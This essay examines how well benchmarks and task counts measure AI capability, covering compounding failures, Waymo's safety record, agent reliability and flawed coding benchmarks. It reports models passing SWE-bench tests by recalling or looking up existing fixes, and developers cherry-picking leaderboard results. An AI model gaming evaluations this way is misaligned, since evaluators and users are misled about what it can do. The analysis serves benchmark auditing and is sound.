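| Benchmark | Typical work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
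| GDPval | Research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | 4% |

Brand and Burnham suggest that the Remote Labor Index is harder partly because its projects take people much longer. But the Center for AI Safety later found that success within the index did not fall as human time rose, which fits the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found in a very different set of tasks. The table doesn't support the explanation either, since the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest and the best score on them was less than half the best score on GDPval.

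The kind of work seems to matter much more. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, using a spreadsheet and some web research. A typical freelance project is to make a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Language models are far better with text than with images, video and sound. The Remote Labor Index also favours work that evaluators can look at or listen to in a web browser, so it leaves out back-end programming (the code behind a website or app that users don't see), which would probably have suited the models better.

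The counts also depend on where the tasks come from. The freelance projects are mostly real jobs that clients paid for, with all their fiddly details, while professionals wrote the GDPval tasks for the benchmark. APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder and surrounded them with irrelevant files. Such tasks may be a good test of how an agent copes with clutter, but they could easily be harder than a banker's usual work.

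In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts compare AI work with a professional's, so the gap in scores comes mostly from which tasks the researchers included and less from the human standard. An insurance office would probably learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index. Averaging the two scores into one figure for "computer work" would make sense only if someone knew how much of each kind of work the economy contains.

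### Partial credit

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives the lowest of these figures. It contains over 1,000 long, non-physical professional tasks in 55 fields, collected with the help of more than 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, AI agents fully completed fewer than 1% of tasks on average.

This figure covers only the hardest tier, and it averages over many combinations of model and harness, so a weak combination lowers it even if the best one does well. It also counts only full passes. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents manage their running time, explains that the benchmark's grader gives each task a score between 0 and 1, and that only a 1 is a full pass. An agent that scored 0.9 on every task would have an average score of 90% and a full pass rate of zero.

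It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read an average score as the share of tasks completed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models in October 2026 on work that their research organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% of the points on a marking scheme. A system could score 65% on every task without finishing any of them to the required standard. How much the missing points matter depends on the job, since one bad step can spoil some kinds of work and hardly affect others.

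### Adding up abilities

Another approach is to count human abilities instead of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores still show how such an index works.

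An obvious objection is that nothing justifies equal weights. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Without memory storage, its total would be 63%. If memory storage carried half the weight, on the grounds that nobody can learn a job without it, the total would be 32%. The scores can't be used to decide which weighting is right, a problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about any overall measure of intelligence.

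The comparison between the two models depends less on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights, though the size of its lead varies with them.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because a plain average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would prevent this. It would also give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same total, zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. Like judging models by their remaining failures, this would hide all the progress between the two. Publishing all ten scores avoids both problems, but the result is harder to quote.

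The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025, take roughly that approach. They rate AI on separate five-level scales for nine areas, including language, vision and social interaction. This avoids the arbitrary weights, but somebody still has to decide where each level begins, and an employer can't tell from a rating of 3 in language which tasks to hand over to AI.

### Tasks nobody sets

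Steve Newman, a software engineer, thinks the most important choice is which tasks to test, and that testers hardly notice making it. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, he lists things people couldn't yet hand to an AI, such as managing a room full of third-graders, troubleshooting an underperforming team and reminiscing with an old friend. Nobody records these as failures, because AI isn't yet eligible to attempt them. Testers prefer tasks that need little outside context and have clear right answers. These are also the easiest tasks to train AI on, so the share at human level will tend to be higher among tested tasks than among all tasks.

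He compares this to a robot that wins Olympic gold at skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing but has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or wrestled anyone. Someone who overlooked those gaps would think it was ready to win everything. In a later post, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, he adds that people predict AI will soon do everything humans can, but they have never listed what humans can do. Experts who estimate how much of the distance AI has covered face the same difficulty.

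One defense of the share-of-tasks framing, made by a reader of Newman's first post, is that many of his examples show a lack of access rather than a lack of ability. An AI could probably say something useful about a struggling team if it could read the team's messages. That is a fair point about the team, but the reader's solution for the classroom was a screen, hidden cameras and an instruction to obey, which eight-year-olds may not follow.

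The stronger reply is that the formula can already count untested tasks as failures. Doing so lowers the invented job's score from 75% to 45%, and a later rise from 45% to 55% would be real progress whatever happened with the other tasks. The set of eligible tasks also grows. For example, Hong and colleagues required models to gather their own context, which tests with self-contained prompts don't require.

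However, a count that covers more tasks may use a looser standard. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) includes physical jobs, weights tasks by working time and finds that about 80% of work is "exposed" to robots or language models. Saying that work is exposed is a much weaker claim than saying that machines can do it as well as people. Anthropic says that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings, and that they can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

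Newman's objection is hardest to answer for work that depends on other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. Mertens and colleagues exclude anything that needs repeated exchanges with someone else. Even if all three counts reached 100%, they would provide almost no evidence about whether AI could run a difficult meeting.

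Researchers could measure this gap by sampling tasks at random from people's working days and recording which ones an AI couldn't attempt. For the invented job, the result would be 45 tasks done, 15 failed and 40 not attempted. Repeating this a year later would show whether AI had got better at the tasks it could already attempt or had started on the other 40.

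## When do the remaining failures matter more than the share of tasks done?

Remaining failures matter more than the share of tasks done when the value of each task depends on the others, as it does in much real work. If an AI agent gets nineteen of the twenty arrangements for a business trip right but books the flight for the wrong day, the traveller may miss the meeting even though 95% of the tasks were done correctly.

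### When every step has to work

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the system succeeds at each with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of completing it is then:

P(job succeeds) = pⁿ

| Success per step | Job of 20 steps | Job of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the share of steps done from 95% to 99% adds only four points, but it removes four-fifths of the failures and more than doubles the number of 20-step jobs that the system completes. For work like this, the failure rate is a better measure of the improvement.

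The formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but real failures often cluster. A system that fails every step in 5% of jobs and no steps in the rest still gets 95% of steps right, and it completes 95% of jobs. A system that fails exactly one step in every 20-step job also gets 95% of steps right, but it completes no jobs.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose a check catches four out of five failed steps, never rejects good work, and gives the system one more try. Success per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and success on the 20-step job from 36% to 79%. Retrying only works if the mistake can be undone, as with a badly written paragraph but not a sent email.

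Measured success rates don't always fall as fast with task length as the simple formula implies. Mertens and colleagues estimated success rates of 68% on ten-minute tasks and 62% on 100-minute ones. If the longer tasks were ten of the shorter ones in a row, with independent failures, the success rate on them would be 2%. Their short scenarios probably made the long jobs easier, but the gap is still a reason to test whole jobs instead of multiplying the success rates of their parts.

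### The last tenth of the work

Failures also limit how much time AI can save. Even if AI instantly does 90% of a ten-hour job, a person still has an hour of work left, so the job goes at most ten times faster. If AI automates a share *a* of the working time, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − *a*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Raising the automated share from 50% to 60% raises the maximum speedup from 2 to 2.5 times. Raising it from 90% to 95% raises the maximum from 10 to 20 times, so the last few tasks can be worth more than all the earlier ones. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If nine hours of a ten-hour job are automated and people spend a tenth of that time checking, the job takes 1.9 hours and goes only about five times faster.

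Economists have built related models of whole firms and economies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces them to work by Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011. Kremer's O-ring model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, output depends on multiplying together the quality of every task, much like the step calculation, and doing more of one task doesn't make up for doing another badly.

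Because the success rates of a job's steps multiply, each remaining failure matters more as the others disappear. If 19 steps of a 20-step job each succeed 95% of the time, improving the other step from 95% to 99% adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing. If those 19 steps always succeed, the same improvement adds four points.

Weak-link models allow for different degrees of substitution between tasks. In a simple version with two equally weighted inputs, *A* is the work AI speeds up, *H* is the work people still do, and output is:

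Y = (½Aᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here *p* is just an exponent, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If both inputs start at 1 and *H* stays there, output changes as follows:

| Elasticity σ | *A* rises to 2.8 | *A* rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0: fixed proportions | No change | No change |
| 0.25 | +24% | +26% |
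| 1 (the limiting case, Y = √(AH)) | +67% | No limit |
| Very high: one can replace the other | +90% | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI's work and human work is 0.25, output would rise by only about a quarter even if AI did its part infinitely well. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no limit to how much output could rise. Whether human bottlenecks will hold AI back therefore depends on how well AI's work can substitute for human work, which we can't learn by counting the tasks AI can do.

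### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is a good place to test the idea because developers leave records at every stage. They save changes in bundles called commits, submit work for review in pull requests, and package the finished product as a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

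Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. With interactive agents added, the total rise was 140%, and with agents that work on their own it was 180%. The full set of tools had these effects at different stages:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
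| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. An agent can write an entire pull request, but a person still has to review it before it goes into the product.

The drop from 180% to 30% probably exaggerates the bottleneck somewhat, because commits vary in how much useful work they contain. An agent may write more code than a person would for the same feature. Developers may also adopt tools just as they get busy, though the researchers matched people on earlier activity and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. They had only indirect evidence on quality and didn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

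A 30% rise in releases is still substantial, but it may not mean more useful software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose while total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

Part of the human bottleneck exists because AI code sometimes fails. If reviewers could trust it more, releases might rise a lot even without agents writing more code.

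### Self-driving cars

In driving, a very high success rate can still be far worse than the human one. According to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. A car that avoided such a crash on 99.999% of miles would have ten per million, nearly 50 times the human rate. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without any such crash before its makers could be 95% confident that it matched human drivers on this measure.

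*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes self-driving cars as delayed "despite astounding progress". They had shown promising results in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest. By 2023, Waymo and Cruise cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but according to the post, they were still not ready for general use.

The post's explanation is that engineers discover hard problems gradually. They can't learn how a car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't meet many emergency crews until it has driven many miles. The author knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

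Waymo then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, puts the 2026 figure at more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets. Permits and the supply of cars must have mattered too, but Waymo probably couldn't have grown this fast if serious crashes had been common.

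The best independent evidence on safety is fairly strong, though it covers a limited period. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The sample was 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives results by city, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

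Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that other researchers can examine. Its human benchmark excludes freeways.

That omission became important in November 2026. As CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states.

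This repeated an earlier failure. Waymo had started freeway rides a year before, paused them in May because of construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but the changes evidently hadn't fixed the problem. Meanwhile, an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

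Both the ban and the crash rate make sense. The DMV was responding to a failure that had a known trigger, persisted after an attempted repair and endangered road workers. Failures like this also cluster in a fleet. If the cars share software, a situation that makes one fail may make the next three fail too, whereas three human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### Average accuracy and reliability

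It is easier to plan around a system that always fails the same tasks than one that fails different tasks every day, though both may have the same average score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the difference using four qualities that matter in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when someone runs the task again.
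- **Robustness:** whether it copes with a reworded request, a changed data format or a broken tool.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

One of their measures of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on repeated runs of a task. Two agents with the same 80% accuracy can score very differently on it. An agent that completes the same 80% of tasks on every run and never completes the others scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36.

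Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each one five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

The detailed results were more mixed. Newer models broke rules less often, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Most models also coped well with broken tools. But many were still sensitive to rewording, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the general tasks, newer models were little or no better than older ones at telling which of their answers were wrong.

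This doesn't show that agents fail as often as they did two years ago, because the researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 70%, it would be far more useful, but its consistency score would fall from 0.64 to 0.16. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

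Its argument for measuring reliability separately is stronger. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average, so the researchers left safety out of their overall score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that most agent failures do little damage but a few are catastrophic.

### Working around failures

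Despite these problems, a 5% failure rate need not rule out using AI. People have long worked with unreliable colleagues and machines by checking the work, keeping the risky parts for themselves, or changing the job.

How well checking works depends heavily on whether an agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, gets 50 wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 40 of the mistakes are among those 100, a person who checks and corrects them leaves ten mistakes in the whole batch. If the agent marks 100 tasks at random, the same effort leaves about 45.

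Waymo deals with many failures by having a remote team help the cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about four remote-assistance stops per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, based on data from the state's regulator. A car that needs help this often isn't fully independent, but it doesn't need a driver on board.

Waymo can also avoid the roads its cars handle badly. During the earlier freeway pause and gradual return, its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, though other things were changing too. Waymo seems to have lost some business without freeways, while the rest of the service remained useful.

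Reorganising work can also raise the speed limit, because 1/(1 − a) assumes that people must still do the remaining hour of work. A company might drop a meeting, standardise a form so that AI can read it, or stop requiring two people to approve a harmless change. The elasticity of 0.25 describes software development as people currently organise it, and nobody knows how much it will rise as they adapt.

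For some purposes, a low success rate is enough. If a system succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 99.4% for 100. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically can keep a correct one and discard the rest. A criminal trying to break into a computer network can keep trying until one attempt works, provided that failed attempts take little time or money and don't alert anyone. In such cases, a regulator can't infer from a 95% failure rate that the system is safe.

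### Which decisions depend on failures

The success rate a system needs depends on how much a failure costs compared with what a success is worth. If a success is worth *V* and a failure costs *L*, using the system pays on average only when its success rate is above *L*/(*V* + *L*). If a product description saves $10 when it's good and costs $10 to fix when it's bad, the system breaks even at 50%. If a payment saves $10 when it's right and loses $990 when it's wrong, the system breaks even at 99%. The average is a poor guide when one failure could kill someone or bankrupt the company.

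| Decision | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Letting a system act unattended | How often and how badly it fails, and whether anyone can undo the damage |
| Giving staff a tool whose work they check | The share of tasks it does well enough, and the time checking takes |
| Estimating how much faster a whole job could go | The working time people still have to put in |
| Judging whether systems are improving | The share of the same tasks done at two dates |
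| Assessing whether a system could help someone cause serious harm | Its best result over as many attempts as that person could make |

Different decisions about the same system can require different evidence. To decide whether to allow Waymo's cars on freeways, the DMV needed to know how they behave around roadworks and police, which it couldn't learn from millions of safe miles on city streets. The crash rate on those streets is more useful to someone choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi for a short trip across town.

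## How do benchmark scores overstate and understate capability?

Most of the success rates used in such decisions come from benchmarks, which can make a system look better or worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, did both.

### Two errors in one benchmark

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real bug report or request that a developer resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests taken from the developer's fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and threw out those they found faulty.

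By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

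Most of these faults made the tests unfair. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

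The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3, a good model, kept failing them. A model will keep failing any problem whose tests reject correct answers, so the audit looked where faults were most likely. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those probably have fewer tests that are too strict, since o3 usually passed them, but some of their tests may be too lax.

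A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so 80.9% could have been close to the best score a model could get honestly. But some models solved problems they shouldn't have been able to. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had added this setting in about version 4.1, and it expected the hidden tests to check for it.

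This is contamination, and OpenAI looked for more of it by having GPT-5 question three other models about every problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because a model that reproduces a fix from its training data might have written it without having seen it.

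We can't assume the two errors cancel out. Unfair tests lower every score earned without memorised answers, while contamination favours the model that has memorised the most, especially on the unfair problems.

### Detecting contamination

Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of the problems by itself, and has memorised the answers to a share *m* chosen at random. Its score will be:

score = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

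With *p* at 60% and *m* at 20%, the model scores 68%. On fresh problems, written after its training ended, it would score 60%, and the eight-point gap would reveal the contamination. This works only if the fresh problems are equally hard and there are enough of them. With 500 problems in each set, chance typically produces a gap of about three points, so a gap of eight is fairly convincing. With only 50 fresh problems, chance typically produces a gap of about seven points.

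Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. If a model knows the method, new names or numbers should make little difference. But an alteration can make a problem harder, as Lewis and Mitchell's critics said of the rearranged alphabet. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that fails a version with larger numbers may know the method but be bad at long multiplication.

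Testers can also keep the same problems but change the test conditions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looking up the fix is copying during the test rather than contamination, but it also inflates the score.

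The 63% overstates how much the copying mattered. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%, but it evidently could solve most of them without looking them up. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

### Choosing the best of many tries

A developer can inflate a benchmark score even if no test questions have leaked, for example by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

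In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. They used data on about two million of these contests, mostly from before 2025. The site had let a few companies test many versions of their chatbots privately and withhold the poor results. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

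Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and the random error in each one's rating has a standard deviation of ten points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine. A new round of votes on the winner would show how much, because luck in the first round doesn't affect its rating in the second.

Developers can also tune a model to a test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become better at that kind of question, but the improvement might not carry over to other work. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had asked the organisers why one of those models appeared so rarely. They disclose this, and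 their findings describe the site in early 2025.

### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Even an honest score on a clean test can mislead if the test has low construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of that, but readers then have to take its validity on trust.

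Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labeled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across categories as within them. If the "reasoning" benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more with each other than with those from the "knowledge" benchmarks. In some cases, two benchmarks agreed more because they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they shared a subject.

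The clearest mismatch was BBQ, a set of questions for detecting social bias. Its ranking of models by accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore release a model that is better at reasoning and sincerely report that it is less biased.

The broader result calls for some caution because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If you tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and the long jump, the two rankings would agree closely, because older children do better at both. Models of similar size might show clearer differences between reasoning and knowledge. The study gives good reason to distrust fine distinctions based on benchmark names, but weaker reason to think the abilities are the same.

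### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Automatic scoring can also inflate scores, because it checks only what someone managed to turn into a rule. In software, tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four may still have been useful, since the staff estimated that they would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, and the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on tasks in this set.

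A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. This time they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each AI acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

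After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of that gap reflected how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, which also affected human-written work. The remaining gap may not reflect a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also has several successors.

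One METR result seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, across 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one problem. But with so few problems, the true share with a wrongly rejected change could be as high as about 19%. The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct answer, while METR asked whether they had rejected one that a maintainer would accept. An unfair test that rejects a bad change therefore counts as a fault for OpenAI but not for METR.

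### Broken questions and filtered questions

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review using AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass.

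The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. They could have passed because the tests were lax, because they guessed an unstated requirement, or because they copied a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Knowing that a task is broken is therefore not enough to tell whether it made the score too low or too high.

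A wrong answer key nearly always lowers the score. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43 when Epoch AI corrected it. If the key had been wrong for seven of the original 50, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 86%. Such errors matter little while the best model scores 5%, but they can account for most of the remaining failures once models score well.

Faulty questions also make adversarial filtering riskier than it looks. Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key. A model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only the questions it failed leaves 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about a third. OpenAI found so many faulty problems among those o3 kept failing for the same reason.

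Filtering also selects questions that a model failed by chance, the same problem that Davis and Marcus saw in retesting only old failures. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, it scores zero on the set of questions it has just failed, but it would get about 80% of them right on a second run. The first score on a filtered benchmark is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress, because the next model may seem much better when it has hardly improved.

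A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems, which hides progress at the top of the scale. Two models that score 98% may be equally good, or one may be far better at harder problems that the benchmark doesn't include. The practical maximum can also be well below 100%, as it probably was on SWE-bench Verified. The slow gains on that benchmark in late 2025 could easily have looked like a slowdown in AI progress.

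### One model, two scores

A low score may also reflect poor elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which surprised OpenAI because the model was good at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view as the game went on.

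OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found something similar with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for its standard harness and for one that uses the memory features OpenAI built for its models:

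| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better at its lowest setting with the memory features than at its highest setting without them. Many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. Sol had used the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still huge.

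ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same minimal set-up. That seems reasonable, though the same set-up can still favour some models. Sol's training had led it to rely on its earlier reasoning, which the standard harness did not keep. The harness with memory seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves.

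GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's version of the GDPval tasks, may show a different problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would win about 44% of direct contests between them. At maximum effort, Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. It may have stopped too early, but Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that, and the lower score could have another cause. A tester could find out by telling Astra to keep working and check its results, which helped GPT-5 on the original GDPval.

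### Budgets and refusals

A limit on time, money or steps lowers a score only if the model would have made good use of more. Raising the limit tests this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so the step limit wasn't lowering its score. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, but it wrote six times as much text per task and cost about $72 per task, compared with about $26 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would have scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 if the budget had been tight enough.

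Evaluators need to count refusals separately from failures. Suppose a model solves 68 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, fails 17 and refuses 15. Its score is 68%, but it solved 80% of the tasks it attempted. The 68% figure is right for a customer who needs the work done, since a refusal is no use to them. The 80% figure is a better starting point for judging how dangerous the model could be, because someone may find a way round the refusals.

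### All or nothing

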